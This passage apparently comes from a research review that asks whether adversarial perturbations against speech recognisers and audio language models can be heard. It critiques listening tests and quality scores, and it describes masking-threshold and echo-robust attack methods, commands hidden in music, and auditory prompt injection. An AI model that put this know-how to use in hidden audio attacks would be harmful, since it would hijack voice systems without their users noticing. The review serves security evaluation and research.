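In the vocal part, almost every perturbation was well below the −32 dB limit by both formulas. In the background part, most exceeded the limit when the researchers used averages, and about half exceeded −20 dB, which is a tenth of the background's amplitude. Listeners probably hear the perturbation before and after the word, where little sound covers it.

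Vadillo and Santana give both figures for ten clips on a demonstration page. One clip scores exactly −32 dB by the customary formula but −7 dB by the average in the background. The two figures differ by 16 to 27 dB depending on the clip, so a stricter customary limit would not solve the problem. Which clip is worse can also depend on the measure. A clip at −30 dB by the customary formula has a background figure of −13 dB, while one at −35 dB has a background figure of −8 dB.

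Vadillo and Santana consider the background figure closer to human judgement. However, they assume that a recording contains a single word when they split it. In a sentence, the stretch that holds 95% of the energy also contains the pauses between words.

### Could listeners distinguish the loud recordings?

Vadillo and Santana's test was too small to support their conclusion that perturbed loud recordings were "not distinguishable" from clean ones. Listeners answered correctly in 20 of 36 trials. They needed 24 correct answers for a significant result at the 5% level, since someone who guesses gets 23 or more right 6.6% of the time and 24 or more right 3.3% of the time. If the listeners' true success rate had been 60%, the test would have detected a difference from guessing only about 26% of the time.

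Under the simple model of ABX from the previous section, the upper end of the confidence interval, 72%, corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, or 87% correct in forced choice. The result is consistent both with guessing and with hearing the change most of the time. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the interval treats the 36 answers as independent although they came from six people.

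The evidence for a difference between the groups is much stronger. Chance is very unlikely to explain 35 correct answers for quiet recordings and 20 for loud ones, even allowing for the different listeners in each group.

The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), has 36 participants instead of 18 and reaches the same conclusion about the measures. The larger sample makes that conclusion more secure, but would not be enough to show that loud recordings are indistinguishable. If listeners' true rate of correct answers were 60%, even a test with 72 ABX trials on loud recordings would fail to detect a difference about half the time.

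A more recent test had a similar problem. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) perturbed the input of models that remove noise from speech. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers did 12 ABX trials each and got 59% right, which would be significantly above chance if the 180 answers were independent. An analysis that allowed for differences between listeners and between clips put the lower bound at 47.8%, just under the 50% expected by chance. Schwarzer and colleagues call this preliminary support for imperceptibility but acknowledge that a less conservative analysis might have found a significant difference.

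### PESQ and STOI

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), one of two older scores from speech research, dates from 2001 and was meant for telephone networks and speech compression. It estimates how loud the original and altered recordings would seem at every moment and frequency, then turns the differences into a predicted opinion score with a maximum of about 4.5. *A Phase Synthesizer for Decorrelation to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (2025) equates a score of 3 with slightly annoying damage, so a PESQ of 3 predicts that people will hear the change.

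STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how well people can understand the words. It tracks how the level in each frequency band rises and falls over about 0.4 seconds, and correlates the pattern in the altered recording with the pattern in the clean one. A score near 1 means that the patterns closely match. A faint, steady hiss hardly changes the pattern, and the standard program first discards frames in which the clean recording is nearly silent, so a recording can have a very high STOI and still have an obvious hiss between words.

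Some researchers nevertheless use STOI as a measure of audibility. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a tool that alters voice recordings so that others cannot clone the voice. It notes that a limit on amplitude does not fully represent human perception, and relies mainly on STOI to keep the change unobtrusive. Schwarzer and colleagues found that high STOI scores become misleading when a program optimises for them. When they tried to make noise-removal models output a chosen sentence, the output scored above 0.5 against that sentence, but a listener could make out "at most a faint robotic hint" of it.

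*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It studies perturbations computed on a public speech recogniser and then used against private versions fine-tuned from it. These perturbations raise the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. To make them "nearly imperceptible", Nafez and colleagues require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, which means the perturbation has at most about 1/500 of the power of the speech. They enforce this by capping the perturbation's amplitude at a limit based on the average power of the whole recording.

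Nafez and colleagues rely entirely on computed scores. They report a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0 for about four hours of perturbed Polish speech. The perturbation's strength varies little over time, so it forms a steady background hiss. They attribute the lower PESQ mainly to this hiss in the silences between words, and they acknowledge that it may be faintly audible in pauses.

The hiss may be more noticeable than "faintly" suggests. In *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), 14 people rated 80 clips, 60 of them adversarially altered. The originals averaged 4.5 out of 5. When the attack changed the waveform directly, listeners rated clips with an average PESQ of 3.6 at 3.6, and clips with an average PESQ of 2.35 at 2.7. If the clips in *TransferBreaker* follow the same pattern, listeners would rate them a little above 3.

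The same perturbations would appear much weaker if measured by relative loudness. The peaks of speech are typically 15 dB or more above its average level, so a perturbation at the 27 dB limit would have a relative loudness of about −42 dB or lower. That is well within the −32 dB limit that Vadillo and Santana found inadequate.

Other recent work allows a more audible change. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, report signal-to-noise ratios of 16 to 18 dB. They aimed for noise that people find acceptable, and they report that they achieved this in their listening experiments.

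### Learned measures

Since no formula captures hearing well, some researchers train neural networks on listeners' judgements. UTMOS, for example, was trained on ratings of synthetic speech and predicts the quality of a single clip. It doesn't compare the clip with the original, so it can't detect whether the clip has been altered. CDPAM compares two clips, and its 2020 predecessor was trained on differences that listeners could only just notice, which is closer to what is needed to study perturbations.

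How well these measures agree with listeners depends on the sounds. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) and *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (2025) tested them on speech from neural codecs, which are networks that compress audio. In both studies, SCOREQ, a learned measure, was the best measure for speech. *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025) concerns noise in different frequency bands, where the differences in quality can be very subtle. In that study, ESTOI, an extended form of STOI, correlated best with listeners' ratings.

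| Study | What listeners rated | PESQ | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Toda | Clean, noisy and perturbed speech | 0.90 | not reported |
| *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* | Compressed speech | 0.89 | SCOREQ 0.94 |
| *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* | Compressed clean speech | 0.73 | SCOREQ 0.87 |
| *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* | Subtle differences in noise | 0.45 | ESTOI 0.87, STOI 0.20 |

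The 0.90 for perturbed speech is encouraging, but Huang and Toda's clips ranged from excellent to poor. A score can rank such clips correctly and still fail to distinguish a barely audible change from an inaudible one. In *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs*, several learned measures that don't compare a clip with its original levelled off at high quality, where a nearly inaudible perturbation would fall. Even the ESTOI result is less reassuring than it looks, because ESTOI scores and listeners' ratings followed noticeably different trends across frequencies.

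The ranking of measures also changes with the type of damage. *Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025) tested noisy and reconstructed recordings of the wearer's own voice and found that ESTOI agreed best with listeners, while some learned measures were among the worst. In the University of the Basque Country statement *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021), Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different measures and that finding a general one remains an open problem.

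Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, collected judgements from 200 volunteers, who heard a piece of music and two altered versions and had to choose the version that sounded more like the original. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their choices. Three learned measures from other work, CDPAM, NOMAD and SESQA, had similar correlations, from 0.21 to 0.27. A network that Liu and colleagues trained for this task reached 0.65.

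These figures may not apply to adversarially perturbed speech. The altered versions included random noise, changes in speed of up to 20% and shifts in pitch of up to five semitones, but none was computed to fool a particular model. The changes in speed also made the signal-to-noise ratio less reliable, because it compares recordings sample by sample and the samples no longer lined up.

Learned measures are neural networks, so adversarial perturbations can fool them too. Huang and Toda computed changes to clean speech that severely degraded it while keeping the UTMOS score high. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried learned measures as targets while computing their perturbations, the noise-removal models produced noise that fooled the measure. A good score is therefore weak evidence of what people hear if the program that made the perturbation also optimised that score.

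Measures can also give opposite impressions of the same audio. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports one attack with a score of 0.08 on LPIPS, a learned measure originally made for images, and treats this as low perceptual distortion. The attack's signal-to-noise ratio, adjusted for changes in overall volume, was −1.8 dB, which means the change had about one and a half times the power of the original sound.

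Schwarzer and colleagues made perturbations under three limits derived from the masking threshold. On the sample they published, they themselves heard crackling under the loosest limit, and it disappeared as they tightened the limit. They also scored the perturbed recordings with STOI, two learned measures, a model-based quality score and Whisper's word accuracy. Most of these scores did not differ significantly between the three limits, and Schwarzer and colleagues infer that even the loosest one does very little damage, despite the crackling.

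## Crowd experiments on telling perturbed speech from clean speech

Computed scores can't show whether people hear a perturbation, so Qin and colleagues asked paid online listeners. Their 2019 study is probably still the most informative one on speech perturbed to fool a speech recogniser. They ran three tests on the same kinds of clip, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Keeping a perturbation under the masking threshold

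A plain limit on amplitude allows as much change in a pause as under a loud vowel. Qin and colleagues instead calculated the masking threshold of each clean recording and penalised the perturbation wherever its spectrum rose above that threshold. For each short stretch of sound, the penalty is

penalty = (1/K) × Σ max(pₖ − θₖ, 0)

Here pₖ is the level of δ in frequency band k, θₖ is the masking threshold of the clean recording in that band (both in decibels), and K is the number of bands. A band adds nothing to the sum if the perturbation is below the threshold, and adds 6 if the perturbation is 6 dB above it. Engineers call this a hinge penalty because its graph is flat up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line.

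The penalty doesn't limit total energy, so a masked perturbation can be much stronger than an unmasked one as long as the speech covers it. It also doesn't guarantee that every component stays below the threshold, because the calculation balances that aim against making the recogniser output the target phrase. The hearing model behind the threshold is strict in one respect, because it assumes that the strongest component of the recording plays at 96 dB, which is louder than most people listen.

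### Three questions about the same clips

The recogniser was Lingvo, a Google system in which one neural network turns sound into text. Qin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 audiobook recordings and picked 100 of them at random for the listening tests. For comparison, they perturbed the same 100 recordings with the same target phrases using Carlini and Wagner's method, which ignores masking.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each person took one of three tests, each with 20 comparisons, and could replay the clips. The researchers asked everyone to wear headphones. They also mixed in a few questions with obvious answers and excluded the three people who got these wrong.

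In the first test, listeners heard one clip and said whether it had any background noise, such as static, echo or people talking. In the second, they heard two versions of a recording, knew that one was a modified copy of the other, and chose the one that sounded more natural. In the third, they said whether two clips were identical.

| Answer | Clean | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
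| Clean clip chosen over the perturbed one | 50% expected | 66% | 82% |
| "This clip is identical to the clean one" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. If the 77 remaining people were split evenly among the three tests, and their answers evenly among the three kinds of clip or pair, each percentage is based on about 170 answers. The 95% interval for the difference in noise reports is then about −5 to 13 percentage points, so masked clips may have sounded somewhat noisier. The 66% in the second test is about four standard errors above chance, which is unlikely to be luck. The 9-point gap in the third test would be barely significant if all answers were independent, but answers from the same person are not independent.

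### Not noisier, but still detectable

The d′ formulas given earlier put the first two tests on one scale. For masked clips, they give

noise question: z(23%) − z(19%) = −0.74 + 0.88 ≈ 0.14

choice between two clips: √2 × z(66%) ≈ 0.58

These values are rough because they pool people who differ in hearing and in how readily they report noise. Both tests give a d′ of about 1.3 for the unmasked clips, and their results differ only for the masked clips.

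A strict criterion explains only part of this. Listeners were cautious, calling only 19% of the clean clips noisy, but equally cautious listeners with a d′ of 0.58 would have called about 38% of the masked clips noisy, and the actual figure was 23%. Chance may explain some of the gap, because each percentage comes from 170 answers and the 95% intervals for the two d′ values overlap.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Carlini and Wagner's method adds a small change throughout the recording, which people would naturally describe as background noise. A masked perturbation follows the spectrum of the speech, so it might sound like a slight roughness in the voice. Listeners might not report this roughness as static or echo, but it could still make a clip sound less natural than the original.

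Listeners did not find the masked clips significantly noisier than clean ones, but they could tell the two apart more often than chance. Qin and colleagues consider the first test the most representative of a real attack, which seems right for security. The second test is the relevant one for whether a model responds to sound people cannot hear, and by that standard the perturbations in the masked clips, as a group, were audible.

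The average doesn't show how many of the perturbations were audible. Listeners who plainly heard the change in 32% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 66%, and so would listeners who heard a very faint change in every pair. In the first case, about two thirds of the perturbations might have been inaudible to these listeners, yet all of them made Lingvo output the target phrase. Telling the two cases apart would require many answers about each clip.

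Trained listeners would probably also score higher. People were about 3% better at telling perturbed from clean clips in the second half of the session than in the first, a statistically significant improvement after ten comparisons. Because listeners improve with practice, the ITU's BS.1116 requires training before the test.

Comparing a masked clip with an unmasked one is much less revealing than comparing it with a clean one. Listeners preferred the masked clip to the unmasked one 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred a clean clip to the unmasked one (82%). The direct comparison still showed that masked clips sound worse than clean ones. When one clip has an obvious flaw, a slight flaw in the other makes little difference to the choice. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, a 2020 paper on systems that identify people by voice, relies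 on a comparison between masked and unmasked clips. Thirty participants compared the two versions in 20 pairs, and the masked perturbations were less noticeable despite having more energy. This supports masking as a way to make perturbations harder to hear, but it doesn't show that they are inaudible.

### Perturbations that survive echo

The recogniser received all of these clips as files. When Qin and colleagues simulated playing them in a room, neither the masked nor the unmasked perturbations ever produced the target phrase. In a room, the microphone picks up echoes from the walls as well as the direct sound. The echoes alter the waveform, so a perturbation fitted closely to one recording stops working.

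To survive echo, a perturbation must work in many different rooms, which leaves fewer ways to keep it faint. Qin and colleagues computed such perturbations with a looser limit on amplitude, and these produced the target phrase in 63% of attempts in simulated rooms they had not used before. Loosening the limit further raised the success rate to 65%. Adding the masking penalty made the perturbations harder to hear but reduced the success rate to 50%.

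They then repeated the three listening tests:

| Answer | Clean | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Original picked out correctly | 50% expected | 89% | 97% |
| "This clip differs from the clean one" | not reported | 71% | 95% |

For masked clips built to survive echo, d′ is about 2.5 in the first test and 1.7 in the second, compared with 0.14 and 0.58 for perturbations that did not have to survive echo. Masking could not hide a change of this size, but when listeners compared masked and unmasked echo-proof clips directly, they found less distortion in the masked one 91% of the time.

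The share of clean clips that people called noisy fell from 19% in the first study to 6%. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Because this share can change between tests, every test needs its own clean clips. Using the first study's 19% as the baseline would have given a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2.5 for the noise question.

The trade-off also appears with real loudspeakers. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, made recordings that still fooled the recogniser when played aloud, though only for phrases of two or three words. In their Mechanical Turk test, between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the recording, but nobody heard the phrase the recogniser was meant to transcribe.

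### Other listening tests

Before Qin and colleagues, two groups had reported ABX scores close to chance. In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Adi and colleagues tested 100 clips made to fool a speech recogniser on about 100 people, with at least nine listeners per clip. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, which Cisse and colleagues concluded was not significantly different from chance. But if the answers, of which there were at least 900, were independent, people who were only guessing would score that high about 1% of the time. Allowing for repeated listeners and clips would weaken this evidence, but the result still does not clearly show that people could not hear the difference.

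Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples*, studied systems that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Eight listeners each judged 50 pairs of clean and perturbed recordings and were right 54% of the time, which is compatible with guessing for 400 answers. The perturbation was also easier to miss because Kreuk and colleagues had rebuilt both versions from their spectrograms, which leaves flaws that can cover a faint change.

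Under the simple model of ABX used earlier, 54% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, the same sensitivity as the 66% that Qin and colleagues found with forced choice. The two scores that look like guessing may therefore come from perturbations about as audible as the one Qin's listeners detected.

#### Thirty-five listeners and a speech-quality model

Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that predicts how people would rate a recording. Their perturbations had a relative loudness below −30 dB. Thirty-five people listened to 30 pairs of clips and said whether the clips in each pair differed. Twenty-one pairs contained a perturbed clip, and the other 9 were identical. At most 10 listeners called any one pair different. Two pairs reached 10, and one of those was an identical pair.

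Each person gave between 8 and 17 correct answers. Lin and colleagues compared this with the 15 expected from coin-flipping, found nobody significantly above it, and concluded that the perturbations were likely imperceptible. But 15 is the wrong baseline for people who mostly answer "identical". Someone who hears nothing and always gives that answer gets 9 right, because only 9 pairs are identical. In general, a listener who calls a share q of all pairs different, whatever they contain, can expect

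9 + 12q

correct answers, or about 13 if q is 30%.

The test could also miss people who did hear the perturbations. A listener who heard the change in 10 of the 21 perturbed pairs and never reported a difference in an identical pair would score 19, which would still count as guessing under Lin and colleagues' criterion. A better analysis would compare how often listeners said "different" for perturbed pairs and for identical pairs. Two of the three collections the researchers used contain noisy recordings, in which a perturbation is easier to hide. The results support the weaker conclusion that most listeners noticed nothing in most pairs.

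#### Twenty-five listeners and a refined masking model

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) used a more detailed model of masking than Qin and colleagues, one that distinguishes tones from noise-like sounds, which mask other sounds to different degrees. The masked perturbations averaged a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for unmasked ones, so the masked perturbations had nearly 40 times as much power relative to the speech.

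Listeners nevertheless found the masked perturbations harder to hear. They called 36% of the masked clips clean, compared with 14% of the unmasked clips and 82% of the originals. They judged 44% of pairs containing a masked clip to be identical, compared with none of the pairs containing an unmasked clip and 90% of the pairs that were identical. However, they picked out the original 80% of the time, whether the other clip was masked or unmasked. For the masked clips, this result gives a d′ of 1.2, and the judgments of whether a clip was clean give 1.3. Both are well above the values for Qin and colleagues' masked clips.

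The percentages are imprecise because each is based on only about 50 answers. Each listener heard just two clips of each kind, so one unusual clip can change a percentage a lot. The listeners were colleagues and friends of the researchers and used any phone or computer they liked. About a third listened over loudspeakers, which probably made faint changes harder to hear. But the web player showed a small picture of each waveform, so some people may have seen a difference they did not hear.

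Ettenhofer and colleagues also made noisier perturbations meant to survive echo. Listeners called only 6% of the masked ones clean and never judged one identical to its original. When played in a real office rather than in simulation, these perturbations mostly failed, with word error rates of about 95% or more against the target phrases. Unmasked perturbations fitted to the office's likely echo produced the full phrase in 8.4% of attempts.

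### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The best recent detection test is the ABX test in Schwarzer and colleagues' study of noise-removal models, where expert listeners scored 59%. The researchers kept the perturbation 16 dB below the calculated masking threshold because listeners in earlier studies had detected perturbations designed to stay under the threshold itself. They also accounted for masking across time.

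The 59% looks weaker than the 66% of Qin and colleagues, but ABX is a harder task:

| Perturbations | Test | Correct | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | ABX | 53.7% | 0.6 |
| Kreuk and colleagues | ABX | 54% | 0.6 |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | Forced choice | 66% | 0.6 |
| Qin and colleagues, masked and echo-proof | Forced choice | 89% | 1.7 |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, masked | Forced choice | 80% | 1.2 |
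| Schwarzer and colleagues, masked | ABX | 59% | 0.9 |

Expert listeners may explain why Schwarzer and colleagues' figure is not lower, and its uncertainty range includes zero. Their test had two attention checks, in which the perturbation was 16 dB above the masking threshold and easy to hear. The limit on the perturbation was 32 dB lower in the real clips. Pairs with perturbations between these two levels would have shown whether the listeners could hear a faint change at all, which BS.1116 requires before anyone accepts a null result.

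No comparable test seems to exist yet for speech perturbed to attack a current speech recogniser or audio language model. The closest is *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which studies attacks on language models that take spoken commands. In ABX trials with background sound, 32 people did not reliably pick out the attack. But the attack uses sound near the upper limit of hearing, so the result has little bearing on changes hidden within ordinary speech.

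Other recent studies tested listeners, but not on whether they could tell perturbed audio from clean audio. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which is about protecting conversations from speech recognisers, listeners rated the sound quality and wrote down the words. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* treats high quality ratings for adversarial music as proof of imperceptibility, although people can like a piece of music and still hear that someone has changed it. Liu and colleagues collected judgements of music that rank the altered versions but do not show whether any change was inaudible.

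*Perceptible or Not?* (2026) reports a detection test, but the changes were ordinary signal processing, not adversarial perturbations. Twenty people aged 20 to 25 compared 40 recordings with altered versions, and a majority vote decided whether each type of change was perceptible. Only one type was consistently perceptible. The listeners agreed with each other well, but a majority rule counts a change as imperceptible even if 9 of 20 people hear it.

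Some papers describe their attacks as "imperceptible" without testing them on listeners. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) evaluates an attack on 13 audio language models and relies on computed scores, including a PESQ of 3.16 for speech. The attack also adds echo to the recording, but the scores compare the result with a version that already has echo, so they don't measure how noticeable the echo is.

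*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes perturbations that protect a voice from cloning, with most of the change kept under a masking threshold. Its evidence on sound quality also comes entirely from computed measures. The PESQ scores average between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on the cloning system. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that people would hear the change.

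## Ratings of sound quality and reports of the words heard

In many studies of perturbed speech, listeners rate how good a clip sounds, judge whether it could be an ordinary recording, or report the words in it. A perturbation can pass any of these tests and still be plainly audible, so they are less strict than asking whether listeners can hear a difference. The results do indicate what changes an attacker could make without arousing suspicion, and some are also good evidence that listeners heard the perturbation.

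### How good perturbed clips sound

Schönherr and colleagues tested their perturbations in a soundproof room with headphones, so neither background noise nor cheap loudspeakers could hide the change. They had attacked Kaldi with perturbations shaped to stay below hearing thresholds like those used in MP3 compression. The test included versions allowed to exceed the thresholds by up to 0, 20 or 40 dB, and one that ignored the thresholds altogether.

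Thirty people rated these four versions in a MUSHRA test. Three of the raters failed the usual checks, which left 27. The test used nine recordings: three of speech, three of music and three of twittering birds.

The hidden original scored 100 in almost every case, and the perturbed versions usually scored lower. Schönherr and colleagues plot the ratings without stating averages, but they report that the masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original, for only one bird recording. For the other eight recordings, including all the speech, the masked versions therefore probably tended to score at least 20 points below the original. If so, most listeners very likely heard the change.

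A score of 61 to 80 still counts as "good" on this scale, so the perturbed clips may have sounded acceptable. Schönherr and colleagues also note that the victim of an attack would not have the original for comparison. They conclude that some perturbed files were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and the only example they describe is the bird recording.

The thresholds were not hard limits, which may explain why people heard so much. In a separate set of 72 speech recordings, perturbations at the strictest setting still exceeded the thresholds by 3 dB on average, counting places where they stayed below as zero. Perturbations that ignored the thresholds exceeded them by 10 dB. The averages were lower for music, at 2 and 5 dB respectively. Perturbations are harder to hide in speech because the perturbation has to stop the recogniser from transcribing the spoken words as well as make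 it output new ones.

The strictest setting got slightly higher ratings than the other two, but only its advantage over the loosest was statistically significant. With a strict limit, the computation also needs more steps to succeed, and each step can add noise. By signal-to-noise ratio, the middle setting was better than the strictest, at 21.8 dB compared with 19.4 dB.

The scores are difficult to compare with those from other MUSHRA tests because Schönherr and colleagues replaced the standard's filtered anchors with a clip whose perturbation ignored the thresholds. People tend to judge a clip against the others in its set, so one very noisy clip can raise the scores of the rest. The replacement anchor scored lowest for every recording, and significantly lower than the masked versions overall, so masking did help.

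### Could it be an ordinary recording?

Travers and colleagues gave up imperceptibility as a goal. They studied speaker identification, in which a model works out who is talking, and had in mind a bank that checks callers by voice. The bank has never heard the original recording, so the attacker's version can sound different from it as long as it is plausible. They call a recording plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs for that application think it could have arrived naturally, for example over a noisy phone line.

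On this definition, a hiss can be both audible and plausible. Travers and colleagues add that an imperceptible change is always plausible, which is true only if the original audio was plausible. For example, a song played during a call to a bank would seem out of place even if the change to it were inaudible.

They also argue that a test on Mechanical Turk cannot establish imperceptibility, because that would require a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. They think a crowd test is adequate for plausibility, since they consider the workers' hearing and equipment irrelevant to it.

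Playback equipment matters in a listening test whenever the people who will judge the audio in practice listen more carefully than crowdsourced listeners do. A laptop loudspeaker in a noisy kitchen can hide a hiss that a fraud investigator with good headphones would find suspicious.

Travers and colleagues began their own study with 150 workers. Each worker first heard six example clips with the expected answers, in place of professional training, and then rated 30 clips, some of them simple tones, as normal, abnormal or unsure. The researchers excluded anyone who called a tone normal, admitted to answering at random or could not hear the clips properly, which left 119 people.

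| Clips | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings, picked at random | 30% |
| Ordinary recordings, picked because they were noisy | 46% |
| Strong perturbation, Travers and colleagues' own method | 62% |
| Strong perturbation, method adapted from image attacks | 76% |
| Command hidden in a song | 94% |
| Speech with an added tone | 94% |

The song came from an attack whose makers had worked hard to hide the command, yet almost everyone rejected it.

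The strong perturbations could be a hundred times larger than the weak ones, and Travers and colleagues describe them as evident tampering. But listeners called clips with one kind of strong perturbation normal slightly more often than they did the noisy ordinary recordings. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that a clip can seem plausible even when the change to it is audible.

For two of the three methods, people called weakly perturbed recordings normal at a rate within 5 percentage points of that for the cleanest ordinary recordings and at least 13 points above that for the randomly picked ones. The gap with the random recordings probably arose because Travers and colleagues chose quiet originals for the attacks, while the random recordings had whatever noise they came with, and not because perturbation makes speech sound more normal. Comparing the perturbed recordings with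 unperturbed copies of the same originals would have been fairer. The noisy category also contained only two recordings, so its 46% could be very different with another two.

### What people write down

In the other half of their study, Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to type the words they heard in 21 clips: nine originals, nine perturbed clips and three "difference signals", which contain only the perturbation. Everyone heard the same sentences, but the ones that were perturbed were selected at random. The listeners worked in the same quiet conditions and could replay each clip as often as they liked.

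Listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the perturbed ones. These rates are high because the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and none of the listeners were native English speakers. One listener heard "surged point seven percent in June" as "search point since June".

The listeners heard roughly 3,300 words in each condition, so the two rates differ by less than one word. A match that close is partly luck, because the 95% interval for the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points either way even if every word were an independent trial. The actual interval is wider, since errors cluster by listener and by sentence. Still, the perturbations cannot have made the speech much harder to understand.

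No listener recovered a target phrase. Kaldi transcribed one clip, a sentence about a union's bid for United Airlines, as "deactivate security camera and unlock front door". The listeners' word error rate against the target phrases was far above 100%. The only matching words were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentences.

Nobody recognised any speech in the difference signals either, even though these clips leave out the original speech that might have covered the target phrase. Provided the clips were loud enough to hear properly, masking does not explain why listeners miss the phrase. The perturbation is therefore not a faint voice beneath a louder one, even though it makes Kaldi output a sentence.

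### Why intact words don't mean an unnoticed change

The study used the same kinds of perturbation in its word-reporting and sound-quality tests. The perturbations did not change the error rate for reported words, but people usually rated the perturbed speech below the original. These results are compatible because recognising a word and noticing a noise are very different tasks.

Speech is redundant because the cues to a word are spread over many frequencies and a fair stretch of time, and the rest of the sentence often narrows down what the word could be. Noise has to mask much of this information before a listener can't identify the word, but the listener only has to hear the noise once to notice it, perhaps in a pause. This is why Vadillo and Santana's listeners could name most commands correctly and still pick out the perturbed copies of quiet recordings.

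Word recognition is a very insensitive test of whether a perturbation is audible. If people get nearly every word right in clean speech, their scores will hardly change as the perturbation grows from inaudible to obvious.

### Naming a command and reporting noise

For *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) recruited 200 native English speakers on Mechanical Turk and asked them to listen somewhere quiet. Each person heard 20 clean and 20 perturbed commands. For every clip, they picked the word they heard from a list of ten and said whether they had heard anything abnormal. Anyone who reported noise also had to say where it came from.

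Listeners correctly labelled 93.5% of the clean commands and 92% of the perturbed ones. With 4,000 answers for each type of command, this difference would be statistically significant if the answers were independent, so the perturbations may have made the words slightly harder to recognise.

Du and colleagues report that listeners heard none of the perturbed commands as the attack's target word. This is a little puzzling, because an accuracy of 92% leaves about 320 wrong answers, and about 35 of those would have matched the target by chance if people had chosen at random among the nine wrong words. Perhaps their mistakes fell on similar-sounding words that were rarely targets, or perhaps Du and colleagues counted only the most common answer for each clip.

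Many listeners noticed noise in the perturbed commands, with 38.5% saying "a little noisy" and 10.5% saying "noisy" (49% in total). Du and colleagues describe these as shares of participants, but they are probably shares of answers, because each person answered separately for every clip. Only 7% thought the noise came from the recording itself, and the others blamed their loudspeaker or something else.

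Du and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy. The data support this if "stealthy" means that people hear noise without suspecting the recording, but they don't support the abstract's stronger claim that people cannot distinguish the perturbed clips from clean ones.

Du and colleagues report that people called perturbed clips noisy 49% of the time, but not how often they called the clean commands noisy, so nobody can calculate d′. It would be 1.5 if the rate for clean commands was 6% and 0.9 if it was 19%, the rates in Qin and colleagues' two experiments. It would be 0.4 if the rate was about 35%, as in Vadillo and Santana's.

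Du and colleagues cite the music industry's international federation for the rule of thumb that noise must be at least 20 dB weaker than the original to be imperceptible. The study casts doubt on this rule because listeners reported noise about half the time even though the perturbations against this model met the limit, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.4 dB.

### Phrases hidden in music

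In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma tested music instead of speech, using four-second excerpts from a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. The perturbations made DeepSpeech output one of three short phrases even when a loudspeaker played the clip. Twenty-five people on Mechanical Turk judged each of the six clips.

After the first playing, listeners said whether they had heard anything abnormal. They then learned that the clip contained a voice, heard it again and wrote down any words. After the third playing, they said which of eight phrases they thought it was. This order was well chosen because listeners got more help at each step, so the test measured both what people notice without warning and what they can make out once warned.

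| Music | Target phrase | Signal-to-noise ratio | Heard something abnormal | Picked the right phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 36% | 4% |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 56% | 4% |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 48% | 4% |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 32% | 4% |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 44% | 8% |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% |

No listener wrote down a target phrase at the second step. At the third step, most said they could not tell. Across the six clips, 46 answers named a phrase and 6 of those were correct, while random guessing among the eight phrases would give 5.75 correct answers on average. So there is no sign that listeners extracted any information about the target phrases, although the test would have been more sensitive if it had not let them answer "not sure". Lepori and Firestone's forced-choice experiments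 did not include that option.

In answer to the first question, 13 of the 25 listeners reported nothing abnormal in the clip with a ratio of 0.2 dB. The perturbation in that clip had about 95% of the power of the music and lay between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. Anyone who compared the clip with the original would surely hear a difference, so the answers to this question need more careful interpretation.

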